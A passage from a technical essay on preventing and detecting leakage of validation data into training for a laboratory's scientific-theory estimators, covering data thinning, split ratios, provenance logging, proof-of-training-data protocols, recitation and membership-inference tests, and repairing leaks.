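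A single yes/no result cannot be thinned into independent parts, so the laboratory cannot use thinning on its binding records. It can use data fission, which allows the parts to be dependent as long as the dependence is known. In the version for yes/no data in *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021), the laboratory flips each outcome with a known probability, trains on the flipped outcomes, and then scores each real outcome given its flipped version.

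Suppose the flipping probability is 0.2 and a theory gives binding a probability of 0.8. If the flipped record shows binding, the theory's probability that the compound really bound rises to 0.94. If it shows no binding, the probability falls to 0.5. When this theory is true and its rival gives binding a probability of 0.2, the check keeps on average about two thirds of the evidence that an untouched record would provide. The original outcomes must stay hidden from both models throughout.

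Thinning needs only one training run and can do better than an ordinary split when a few records hold most of the information. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues simulated 42 records, one of which held most of it. An ordinary split left either the training or the test set with very little information, and thinning performed better.

The two parts still come from the same experiment. If a bad batch of protein lowered a measurement, it lowered both parts, and an estimator that has learned the batch's effect from one part will predict the other well. Thinning can test whether an estimator has fitted measurement noise, but not how well it would do on a new experiment. The two tests are easy to confuse because the parts are independent in the sense that thinning guarantees.

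### How much to keep for the check

Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio for the split likelihood ratio test*, looked for the division that gives the test the best chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. The answer depends on *d*, the number of parameters in the full model, and *k*, the number that the hypothesis leaves free. With few parameters, an even split works well. With many, it is usually better to keep less for the check, because the training side has more to estimate. For models with many parameters they offer a rule of thumb:

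share for the check ≈ 0.52 − exp(−2.7*k*/*d* − 1.05)

This gives 17% if the hypothesis fixes every parameter and 49% if it leaves nine tenths of them free. In one example with *d* = 78 and *k* = 24, their more precise algorithm gave 41%, while an earlier formula by Dunn and colleagues gave 51%. In simulations with 2,000 records, the 41% split detected false hypotheses more often than the 51% split.

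Other researchers had recommended a ratio of two thirds. Drton, Shi and Strieder (2022), in *Discussion of "A note on universal inference"*, replied that this is best only with few parameters, and that a ratio below one half did better when *d* was 50 and *k* was 45. They also stressed that changing the ratio preserves the theorem's guarantee, but lowering the threshold does not. The laboratory still has to choose the ratio before it sees how the theories score.

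For cross-fitting with two groups, Strieder and Drton found an even split best. Averaging over repeated random splits at 41% did better still in their example, and with two splits it took a similar amount of computation. Their calculations assume smooth models and large samples, so the exact percentages do not apply to a neural network trained on 300 experiments. The general advice probably does apply, which is that an estimator still improving quickly with more data should get a larger share.

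### Choosing a scheme

The table compares the schemes for the laboratory, counting one run on all 300 experiments as a full run.

| Scheme | Experiments scored | Training cost, in full runs | Are the theories checked too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 60 | 60 | 0.8 | Yes, if the generator has not read the set |
| Cross-fitting, five groups | 300 | 4 | Only with a separate block |
| Predict-then-train, 15 batches | 280 | 7 | Yes, if the generator follows the same schedule |
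| Predict-then-train, five batches | 240 | 2 | Yes, if the generator follows the same schedule |
| Data thinning | 300, using part of each measurement | 1 | Only against measurement noise |

The laboratory can choose by working through these questions in order:

1. Is there enough data for a fixed set? Estimate the correlation within experiments and calculate how many experiments the comparison needs. If the estimator performs almost as well without them, set them aside and train once.
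2. Do the records have a meaningful order in time? If chemists chose later compounds in the light of earlier results, or the theories are meant to predict future experiments, use predict-then-train. Choose the number of batches according to how many training runs the laboratory can afford.
3. If the order does not matter, can the laboratory afford about four full runs? If so, use cross-fitting to rank the theories and keep a final block for checking them. If not, use predict-then-train with a few large batches in random order.
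4. Are there records that cannot go to one side as a whole? Thin them only if the distribution of their errors is well known, and use new experiments to test any claim that goes beyond the existing ones.

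## Recording where every record came from and went

Every way of separating the data, from a fixed validation set to predict-then-train, depends on the laboratory knowing which records each model has used. After a few months this becomes hard to know, because chemists copy results into reports, scripts average them, and the theory generator turns them into theories that lead to more data. A provenance record is a log entry that tracks one data record through these steps. It should let an outsider determine whether a given validation record could have influenced a given estimator.

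### What to write down

Assay 4,117 is a test of compound 212 in acidic solution. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | A 64-character code computed from the record's text | Recognising exact copies |
| Source | Own laboratory, instrument 2 | Finding records with the same habits and errors |
| Date of the event | 12 March 2025 | Comparing with a model's training cut-off |
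| Date of collection | 3 June 2025 | Knowing which versions of the dataset contain it |
| Unit of splitting | Experiment 103 | Keeping related records together |
| Parent records | Raw instrument reading 88,310 | Tracing the record back |
| Derived records | The average for compound 212; a line in a report | Tracing the record forward |
| Models and runs that used it | Theory generator, run 3 | Deciding what the record can still check |

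When a measurement is recorded, nobody knows what others will later derive from it. Each new record should therefore list the records it was derived from, and software can reverse those links to fill in each record's list of derived records. The field for a record's uses should cover every kind of use, including computing an average for rescaling and comparing versions of a model. Each training run needs its own entry, with the dataset version, the code and the starting weights.

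The 2026 Scientist AI design would supply some of these fields, because Bengio and colleagues attach a source and a date to each communication act. They state requirements for converting raw documents into this form but give no algorithm. If a language model does the conversion, the log should identify that model too, since it might fill a gap in a document with a result from its own training data.

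### The graph and the exclusion rule

The entries form a graph whose points are records, theories, models and training runs. An arrow runs from one point to another if the first contributed to the second. The laboratory bars a record from validation if any path of arrows leads from it, or from another record in its unit, to the estimator's parameters.

The rule has to include the unit because influence can also come from a shared parent. Suppose a measurement is in the training data and a press release about it is in the validation data. Arrows run from the measurement to both the press release and the estimator, but no path leads from the press release to the estimator. Training on the measurement may still give the estimator the result reported in the press release. The rule covers this case if every derived record inherits the units of all its parents. For example, an average over experiments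 103 and 104 belongs to both units.

The laboratory does not have to test each record separately:

1. Start at the estimator's parameters and follow the arrows backwards to everything that fed the training run, including the starting weights and any settings that someone chose by looking at data.
2. Keep going until there are no more arrows, and mark every record along the way.
3. Mark the rest of each marked record's unit.
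4. Treat the unmarked records as eligible, except those whose parents are unknown. Those stay out until someone has traced them.

The result applies to only one estimator. In cross-fitting, each of the five estimators has its own list of barred records. For the final check, the laboratory also has to repeat the search from each theory, because a record that never reached the estimator may still have shaped the theory.

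The rule covers any possible influence, however small, so it can be too strict. If chemists chose the compounds for experiment 200 after seeing the results of experiment 103, a path leads from 103 through 200 to any estimator trained on 200. Taken literally, the rule would then bar most early experiments from validation whenever later ones are in the training data. The laboratory can exempt such weak links, but it should do so in writing before it sees any scores. It can also hold out the latest experiments, which cannot have influenced earlier ones.

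### A path through synthetic data

Suppose experiment 103 includes ten tests of bulky compounds in acid, and eight of the compounds bind. The true binding rate for such compounds is 60%, so eight is more than expected. The laboratory keeps the whole experiment out of the estimator's training data but lets the theory generator read it.

1. The generator proposes theory B, with a binding rate of 80% for bulky compounds in acid.
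2. A simulation of theory B produces 10,000 synthetic records, in which about 80% of these compounds bind.
3. Training run 7 fits the estimator to the synthetic records and to experiments 1 to 100.
4. The laboratory checks the estimator on experiment 103.

The graph contains the path assay 4,117 → theory B → synthetic records → training run 7 → estimator, so the rule bars experiment 103. A search of the training files would have missed the problem, because they contain no copy or paraphrase of the assay. Yet the estimator has learned the rate of 80%. On the ten tests in experiment 103, the estimator's log-likelihood is 0.92 nats higher than that of someone who knows the true rate. On ten fresh tests, it would be 1.05 nats lower on average.

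In the 2025 Scientist AI design, the inference machine could learn almost everything through this path, because it can in principle train on the world model's synthetic data alone. Its training files would then contain no real records, so any validation set would look uncontaminated, even one the world model had used. Checking for contamination therefore requires knowing which records the world model has used. More computation would not help, since additional synthetic data would make the inference machine reproduce the world model's theories more closely, including any noise they have fitted.

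How much can leak depends on what passes along the path, and there is a limit if only the text of the theory does. If the binding rate in theory B has to be a whole percentage, the generator has 101 choices. For each choice fixed in advance, the expected likelihood ratio against the true theory is at most 1, by the first step in the proof of the split likelihood ratio theorem. The ratio for the rate the generator picks cannot exceed the sum of all 101 ratios, so its expected value is at most 101. Raising the threshold from 20 to 2,020 would therefore restore the 5% guarantee, provided the true theory's likelihood is exact. If the whole text of a theory depends on the validation data and takes *k* bits, the threshold has to be multiplied by 2^*k* instead of 101. The limit gives little protection when there are many theories, because a thousand theories of 100 bits each can hold 100,000 bits,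 and 12,000 yes/no outcomes contain at most 12,000.

No such limit applies if a neural network trained on the assays generates the synthetic records. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a "teacher" model on the test questions of GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. They then trained a small "student" model to match the teacher's output scores on medical exam questions. The student was never trained on GPQA but answered 74% of it correctly, compared with 26% after ordinary training on other questions, about the level of guessing. Similar questions in the two sets explain little of this. The student still reached 69% when the team replaced the medical exams with school reading tests, which had only two close matches with GPQA. Larger, more modern students scored only 30% to 39%.

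These students learned from the teacher's numerical scores, which contain far more information than a written record. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) also tested students trained only on text from the teacher, and in one condition only on sequences of numbers. Four students gained an average of 3.2 percentage points on GPQA from the number sequences, or about six of the test's 198 questions. I find this result weak. Only one student had a control, and it gained 2.0 points when its teacher had not trained on GPQA, a difference of three questions. With ordinary written answers to unrelated prompts, the difference was ten questions, which is better evidence that generated text can carry test answers.

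The size of the effect may depend on how similar the models are. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that student models pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated data most consistently when both derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this transfer to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. If that is right, training all of a model's parameters would carry less risk. Until the question is settled, the laboratory should treat anything a model generates as derived from all of that model's training data. It should also avoid building the theory generator and the estimator from the same base model.

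### Base models with undisclosed data

If the laboratory fine-tunes an existing language model, the backward search ends at the starting weights. The provider usually does not publish what data went into them, and even a perfect log of the fine-tuning does not supply that information. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to hold training data, similarly points out that a developer could train on private data first and on the trust's data afterwards, so the starting weights need checking as well.

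The concern is realistic, since *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models write out test examples. The laboratory can still make two claims about such a model:

- The model did not train on outcomes from after its cut-off date. As with any time split, the stated date has to be correct, and the provider must not have updated the model since.
- The model did not train on records that never left the laboratory. This fails if someone pasted them into a chatbot whose provider trains on conversations. Mansurov and colleagues cite a review in which about 42% of the papers examined had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in this general way.

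The laboratory cannot rule out that the model was trained on a result published before the model's training cut-off. The provider may have filtered out known benchmarks, but it had no reason to filter out this laboratory's assays. A model's failure to reproduce a record does not show that the record was absent from its training data. The laboratory should therefore exclude every record published before the cut-off from validation.

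The laboratory can avoid the problem by training from scratch, as in the 2026 Scientist AI design, but it then gives up whatever chemistry a large model has learned from text. That loss matters little if the input is just a compound's structure, a concentration and an acidity. The laboratory can also choose a model with a public training corpus, such as one of the Pythia models, whose developer, EleutherAI, also published the exact order of the data. But an open corpus may contain text that other models wrote, and the laboratory would then have to search those models' undisclosed training data too.

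The third option is to keep the base model and run new experiments after its cut-off date. This is probably the best choice for most laboratories, because they need clean data only for the final check. If the check needs 60 experiments, the laboratory has to pay for 60 new ones and can use all 300 old ones for training.

### Hashes, canaries and searches

A cryptographic hash turns a record into a short code that changes completely if the record changes at all. Two records with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so comparing hashes is a quick way to find exact copies. It misses copies that differ at all, even if one has "6.2" where the other has "6.20", so the laboratory should put all records into a standard format before hashing them.

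The laboratory can also publish a hash of the whole validation set before training begins, or deposit it with someone else, so that anyone can later confirm that the records have not changed. It must attach a long random number to each record before hashing. Otherwise, an outsider who knew that assay 4,117 tested compound 212 could hash both possible outcomes and see which hash matched. If the laboratory combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, it can later reveal one record out of 2,400 along with just 12 other hashes and keep the other records secret.

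A sealed set proves that nobody swapped the validation records after seeing the scores, but not that nobody trained on them. Hashing the training data has a similar limit. The method in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) guarantees that the stated data were used and prevents a trainer from later claiming to have used different data, but it does not rule out the use of other data as well.

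A canary string is a long random code that the owner of a dataset puts in every file. Developers who want to avoid the data can filter out any document that contains the code. A model that can complete the code has probably trained on a document containing it, though that document may be a web page that only discusses the dataset. The protection is lost when someone copies the results into a table without the code, so canaries are useful for files that the laboratory shares but nearly useless for facts that others will restate.

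Access logs record who opened the validation files and when, but not what a person remembered or where a copy went after someone downloaded it. They are most useful when the files stay on a server where an evaluation script reads the outcomes and returns only the scores.

With an open corpus, the laboratory can search the text itself. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a typical search, which flags a test question if it shares a run of tokens with the training data. Earlier work used runs of 13 tokens. This team tried lengths from 6 to 13, because shorter runs find more real matches but also raise more false alarms. The training data were synthetic speech, so the team searched the parent records, which were the written text behind the audio. Assay records are difficult to search for this way. An entry such as "compound 212, acid, bound" may be shorter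 than 13 tokens, and shorter runs will match assays that differ only in their outcome.

### Proof of training data

The laboratory's own log convinces outsiders only if they trust the laboratory. A proof-of-training-data protocol is meant to let a trainer convince a sceptical checker which data produced a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed the following procedure:

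1. The trainer hashes every record and combines the hashes, together with a number of its choice, into a seed.
2. The seed fixes the network's random starting weights and the order of the data. The last records in that order can serve as a held-out set, which training skips.
3. The trainer saves checkpoints along the way, then gives the checker the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The checker recomputes the seed, tests the checkpoints for signs of the stated data, and retrains suspicious stretches to see whether they lead to nearly the same weights.

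The tests in step 4 use the fact that networks briefly overfit to the data they were just trained on. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of a record as the average loss on held-out records minus the loss on that record. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, this measure was on average highest at the first checkpoint after training on the record, and then declined. Testing 1% of the data takes 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any retraining.

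It helps that changing a single bit of any record produces a different held-out set, but the trainer still chooses a 32-bit number in step 1, and so can try up to 4.3 billion splits and keep a favourable one. The laboratory can prevent this by taking the number from a public lottery drawn after it has sealed the dataset. It should also shuffle whole experiments instead of individual records, because the original procedure does not keep related records together.

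The protocol is weakest against undeclared additions, the case that matters most here. The memorisation tests cover only declared data. Retraining can reveal additions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places. At 50 tokens per record, 2,400 validation records come to 120,000 tokens, about a quarter of one batch in the GPT-2 run, which had 18,000 batches. A checker who retrained one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints at random would have a 1 in 18 chance of picking the one with the added records. Even if they picked it, the difference might be too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

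The checker in the laboratory's case has the advantage of knowing which records to suspect. The checker can compute the memorisation measure for the validation records at every checkpoint, which may reveal traces that have faded from the final model. This is a good reason to save checkpoints even if no outsider asks for them.

Choi and colleagues also exclude reinforcement learning and schemes that train several models together, because the data are not known in advance and so cannot determine the seed. That would rule out a world model and an inference machine that continuously generate data for each other. But the paper allows training on a series of large batches, with a new seed for each. The laboratory could therefore hash each batch of synthetic records from the world model before the inference machine trains on it.

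*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a method that checks additions more directly. For every training update, the software records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the parameters, and it links the entries so that nobody can alter one unnoticed. It repeats a random sample of updates to confirm that the declared data produce the recorded result. A checker can then ask whether a particular sample was used. Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. Some earlier cryptographic proofs took up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

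Small leaks remain hard to catch. If the software repeats 1% of updates and undeclared data enter *k* of them, the chance that it repeats at least one of those *k* updates is 1 − 0.99^*k*. This is 1% for a single update, 39% for 50 and 95% for 300. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a protected program on its own computer. The checker also needs the initial training state, so an undisclosed base model is still an obstacle.

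Both protocols concern the last arrow in the graph, from the training data to the parameters. In the theory B example, an honest trainer would declare all 10,000 synthetic records and receive a valid certificate, although experiment 103 had shaped those records. The certificate is therefore useful only together with a record of where the training data came from. A laboratory with a small estimator may not need a special protocol. It can give an outsider the log, data and code to repeat the whole training run.

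### Official requirements

Medical regulators have come closest to asking for such a log. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they seek approval for devices that use AI. Reviewers want to know whether the test data are independent of the training data and whether the developers had access to them. The draft recommends that manufacturers provide:

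- how they divided the development data into training, tuning and other subsets, and what they used each one for;
- the controls that keep the test data away from development;
- the clinical sites behind the test data, which should generally differ from those behind the development data;
- how they track versions of the datasets;
- how they generated any synthetic data, and why those data suit the purpose.

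For medical data, splitting by clinical site is equivalent to splitting by source. A full answer on synthetic data would also name the model that generated the data and the data that model had used, though this is not explicit in the draft.

The guidance is still a draft, and its recommendations would not be binding even once final. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

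The European Union's AI Act has a broader but less detailed requirement. Since August 2025, providers that release new general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Under the official template, they list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not individual documents. The laboratory might learn from such a summary that a base model's developer used a particular archive of chemistry papers, and exclude every assay published there from its validation set. If the summary does not mention the archive, the laboratory still cannot treat those assays as unseen, because the training data may include copies from other sites.

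## Finding a leak after training and repairing it

Even a careful provenance record can have gaps. Someone may paste assay results into a report without logging it, or a base model's provider may disclose a new data source after the laboratory has finished fine-tuning. The laboratory then has to find out whether its estimator trained on validation records. It can search the training data for those records if it has the data, but otherwise it has to infer exposure from the model's outputs, which is much less reliable.

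### Searching the training data

Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so developers also search for shared runs of words or tokens, called n-grams. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes matching strings of a fixed length, such as 50 characters. The developers of Tülu 3, an open language model, searched for shared 8-grams and found test questions in several popular training datasets, including questions from MATH in the NuminaMath dataset.

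A single run of tokens shared with the training corpus may be a stock phrase, so the laboratory needs a rule for how much overlap counts. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compute the share of a text's 13-token runs that occur anywhere in the corpus, and accept the text as unseen only if that share is below 20%. An earlier benchmark set the limit at 80%. A 60-token record contains 48 overlapping runs. Changing one token near the middle of a copied record breaks 13 of them and leaves 73% intact, so the copy would still pass as unseen under the 80% limit. Four well-placed changes break all 48 runs, and the copy then passes under either limit.

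Assay records are too short for this method, so the laboratory should instead compare fields such as the compound, concentration, acidity, date and outcome. It should also note whether a match includes the outcome, because a list of planned tests that names compound 212 but has no results cannot show whether the compound bound.

Some corpora are too large or too sensitive to share. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, used a compact index of hashed n-grams to check eight programming benchmarks against the training corpus of StarCoder, a language model for code. Such an index can report a false match, but it does not miss an n-gram that it has stored.

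To find paraphrases, the laboratory can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. For each validation record, the laboratory retrieves the 20 or so closest training records, and a chemist decides whether any of them reports the same test. Closeness alone is weak evidence of a match, because "compound 212 bound in acid" and "compound 212 did not bind in acid" will have similar embeddings. The laboratory can measure how much the search misses by writing paraphrases of 50 validation records, adding them to a copy of the training files and counting how many the search finds.

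A match that includes the outcome proves that the outcome was in the files, and the training log should show whether the run used those files. If the search finds no match, the outcome may still have influenced the training data without producing similar text, as when the results of experiment 103 reached synthetic records through theory B.

### Recitation

If only the model is available, the strongest evidence is for it to write out a validation record that was not in its input. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, tested four public base models in this way on 20 benchmarks:

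1. Give the model several solved examples and one question from a test set.
2. Switch off the settings that normally end the output, so that the model keeps writing after its answer.
3. Compare the extra text with the rest of the test set, leaving out every item that was in the input.
4. Count an item as leaked only if the full question, all its options and the reference answer match, ignoring capitals and spacing.

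The paper then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong. The table shows the results and the leaked share of two benchmarks, HumanEval (programming problems) and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions).

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | OpenBookQA leaked | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
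| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in their original order, including the misspelling "examble". This is hard to explain unless the model had been exposed to the test set.

The fall in ERNIE's average shows how much of its score came from leaked items, but not how far the leak raised the score. ERNIE recited 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its adjusted score could be at most 6 out of 164, or 3.66%. It scored exactly that, so it solved all six problems it had not recited. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published percentages imply that it solved about 92% of the recited problems and 86% of the others. Even the results on the unrecited problems can't establish the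 leak's effect, because ERNIE may have trained on those problems too.

A model can occasionally produce a match without having trained on the test data. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one sentence can construct the other. All four models produced between 12.6% and 14.4% of that test set, including the two that reproduced little else.

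A model's failure to recite a benchmark is weak evidence that its training data were clean. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but adds tests and revises the reference solutions. ERNIE recited only 6.1% of HumanEval+ under the strict rule, probably because it had memorised the original version.

The researchers also ran a looser test on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had finished post-training. They asked it to list a task's instructions, and an automatic judge checked the answer for rules that appeared only in the task's hidden tests. The judge found such rules in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the model's predecessor. In one task, to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, Kimi listed the vocal ranges that the hidden tests required. This is less convincing than word-for-word recitation, since textbooks give standard vocal ranges, but the difference between the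 two models is harder to explain by guessing.

The laboratory can use recitation to detect a leak only if its records contain details that a model could not work out. If a good theory gives each of 20 outcomes a probability of 0.8, a model that has learned the theory will get all 20 right about 1.2% of the time without having seen any of them. The chance of guessing three instrument readings with four arbitrary digits each is one in a trillion.

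### Membership inference

Membership inference, which is meant to detect weaker traces, classifies a record as training data if a score, such as its cross-entropy under the model, falls on one side of a threshold. Such scores were no better than chance at identifying the rain-gauge records in Chronos's training data.

Early results for language models were also poor. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. A model that trains only once on each text in a huge corpus may retain little trace of any one text, and texts inside and outside the corpus may share so many phrases that they are hard to tell apart.

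Other methods had appeared to work better, often because the two groups of texts differed in other ways. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, examined six datasets that researchers had assembled after the models' release. A classifier using only the words in each text, without querying the model, found strong differences between the groups in all six. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can know how often a test gives false positives without a proper sample of data from outside the training set.

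Shi and colleagues built a fairer comparison from the open training data of OLMo 2, a family of language models. They matched training texts with outside texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, until a word-based classifier could no longer tell the two groups apart. Of 18 membership tests, the best ranked a training text above an outside text 68% of the time. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, some tests' results changed by as much as 42 percentage points.

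Such a test is of little use for finding individual leaked records. Suppose 60 of the laboratory's 2,400 validation records have leaked, and the laboratory sets the threshold so that the test flags 5% of clean records. If the scores of leaked and clean records are normally distributed with the same spread, a test that ranks 68% of pairs correctly will flag about 10 of the leaked records and 117 of the clean ones.

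The same test works better on groups of records. With 100 leaked and 100 clean records, all independent, the average scores of the two groups would differ by almost five standard errors. The laboratory can get a fair comparison group by choosing some experiments at random at the start and keeping them away from every model.

A second way to get a known false-alarm rate is to add a random code to each validation record when sealing the set, and to store 99 other codes drawn in the same way but never used. If a model has not trained on the record, the real code has a 1% chance of getting the lowest cross-entropy of the 100. As with canary strings, this method fails if someone copies the results without the code.

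Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to detect leaks. They fine-tuned a second model, called a shadow model, on some benchmark problems but not others, then trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using the code that the shadow model wrote. The classifier's inputs included how closely the code resembled the reference solution, whether it passed the tests and the probability the model assigned to it. In simulated leaks, with a shadow model from a different family than the model under test, the classifier ranked pairs correctly 81–87% of the time according to the paper's text, although one of its tables gives 72% for one combination of models.

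The classifier did worse on a real leak. Earlier researchers had found 108 problems from the APPS benchmark in the training data of StarCoder-7B. The classifier detected 65–69% of them, but the published precision implies that it also flagged roughly 40% of the 108 problems used for comparison. Some of those may be undiscovered leaks. Overall it ranked only 62–65% of pairs correctly. Zhao and colleagues point out that their simulated leaks probably left stronger traces, because the models trained on the leaked problems more directly than they would in ordinary pretraining. When a laboratory makes 50 passes through a small dataset, the training is closer to the simulated case, so membership inference may work better than the results for large language models suggest.

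### Altered, repeated and new records

The laboratory can also compare the estimator's performance on the suspect records with its performance on versions of them that cannot have leaked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of such an experiment, using 89 programming tasks in which other researchers had changed the requirements or starting code. From the original to the changed tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%.

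Lambert warns that a lower score on the altered tasks does not confirm contamination, because the model may simply have practised one format. The altered tasks may also be harder. It would help to give both versions to a second model that cannot have trained on the originals. Only the amount by which the suspect model's score falls further than the second model's would then count as evidence.

The laboratory can run the same test again, which the writers of a mathematics benchmark cannot do. It can repeat a random sample of validation assays under conditions that vary as they did the first time. If the estimator has had no exposure to either set of results, it should on average do equally well on both. An estimator that has memorised the first set will do better on it than on the repeats, because the noise in the repeats is different.

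If the correct theory gives the two outcomes of each assay probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a clean estimator that gets this theory right has a cross-entropy of 0.50 nats on both the original results and the repeats. An estimator that puts half its weight on the memorised outcome has 0.19 nats on the original results and 0.60 on the repeats. If the records are independent, about 15 repeats are enough to put the expected gap two standard errors from zero. With a weight of only 0.1, about 240 are needed. Finding no gap does not rule out smaller effects, or a leak of something that stays the same between measurements, such as a compound's true binding rate.

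The laboratory can test for a leak by giving the likelihood estimator a false theory as input. If the false theory gives the recorded outcome a probability of 0.2, a clean estimator that applies the theory correctly should return about 0.2, while one that has memorised the outcome may return 0.99. An estimator that makes no use of theories would also fail this test, so the laboratory should also run it on experiments known to be clean and compare the results. This requires no new assays and measures the loss of evidence directly.

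### Skywork-Reward

The published case closest to a likelihood estimator trained on its own test data involves reward models, networks that learn from examples of better and worse answers to score a chatbot's output. Chatbots can then be trained to raise that score. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, on about 80,000 pairs of answers. The larger model ranked first on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers.

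The RewardBench team told the dataset's developers that some of their training prompts overlapped with the test prompts. A search for shared 7- to 13-grams found 5,402 contaminated prompts in the dataset. Most came from a set of synthetic prompts and answers generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts. If so, test material had entered the evaluator's training data through Llama's output.

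Liu and colleagues removed the contaminated pairs from that source, which left 445 contaminated prompts from other sources, and retrained both models. The table shows the models' RewardBench scores.

| Category | 8B, original | 8B, retrained | 27B, original | 27B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.0 |
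| Reasoning | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 98.1 |
| Average | 92.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

Both averages rose, although removing leaked data should normally lower a score. The paper states that every category except Chat improved. This is true of the smaller model, but the larger one improved on Chat and got worse on Chat Hard. Removing the remaining matches made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that differ from RewardBench's. This is plausible, because the search matched only the prompts. A different reward model had ranked the answers in the synthetic data, and its rankings may have differed from RewardBench's. In the laboratory's terms, the inputs had leaked, but perhaps not the outcomes. The half-point difference could also be due to chance. The paper reports one run per model and mentions early stopping only for the retrained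 versions, so the data may not have been the only change. The case therefore does not show that training on test data is harmless.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unseen questions that people typed into chatbots. The team checked the prompts against twenty widely used benchmarks and made sure none overlapped. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original test. Contamination is one possible reason, but the topics are also harder, and most questions now have four answers instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

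The original 27B model scored half a point lower than the retrained version on the old test and half a point higher on the new one (75.8 against 75.3). If the leak had inflated the original model's score on the old test, that model should have done worse relative to the retrained version on the new test. Differences this small could be chance, but they give no sign that the leak had helped.

### Repairing a leak

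Suppose the laboratory discovers that the training data for run 7 included an internal report with the outcomes of six of its 60 validation experiments. It can repair the damage in four steps:

1. Freeze the affected conclusions. Mark every theory that the laboratory accepted or rejected with the help of those six experiments as unconfirmed, and pause training. Keep the original files and checkpoints, because deleting the report from the dataset would also delete the evidence.
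2. Trace the leak. Follow the provenance graph from the six experiments to every model, theory and synthetic record they reached, and find the earliest affected run. Then search for other records that took the same route. If one report got into the training data, others from the same folder may have too.
3. Discard the leaked experiments from the validation set, or retrain the estimator without them.
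4. Recheck every theory from the affected period on records that are still clean.

Discarding the six leaked experiments from the validation set takes less work. They become training data, and the other 54 can still be used for the check, as long as nothing in the report reveals their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5 within experiments, the effective sample size falls only from 117 to 105.

The laboratory should use the provenance record, not the estimator's scores, to decide which records to discard. Discarding every record with a suspiciously low cross-entropy would also remove clean records that the estimator predicts well. The estimator would then look worse than it is, and the remaining records could favour one theory over another.

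Retraining is necessary if the leak affects most of the validation set or if nobody can tell which records leaked. In predict-then-train, the laboratory can go back to the checkpoint from just before the leaked batch. If run 7 made 50 passes through all its data in mixed order, the report influenced the model from the first pass, and the laboratory has to start again. The laboratory also has to replace any synthetic records that depended on the leaked outcomes, or they will bring the leak back. If the leak is in a purchased base model, the laboratory may have no earlier version to return to, and running new experiments is the practical solution.

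Retraining changes a network's scores even when the data stay the same, because the starting values and the order of the records are random. The laboratory should therefore train several estimators with different seeds, both with and without the leaked data, to separate the effect of the leak from ordinary variation. It should also repeat the test that found the leak, to catch any copy of the report that the repair missed.

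Rechecking can overturn a result. Suppose theory B led theory A by 5.2 nats on the 60 experiments, but 3.9 nats of that lead came from the six that leaked. On the other 54, B leads by 1.3 nats, or odds of less than 4 to 1, well short of a threshold of 20 to 1. The laboratory should recheck rejected theories too, because memorised outcomes may have led it to reject a good one. It should also recheck theories that the generator proposed later because theory B had scored well.

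### Machine unlearning

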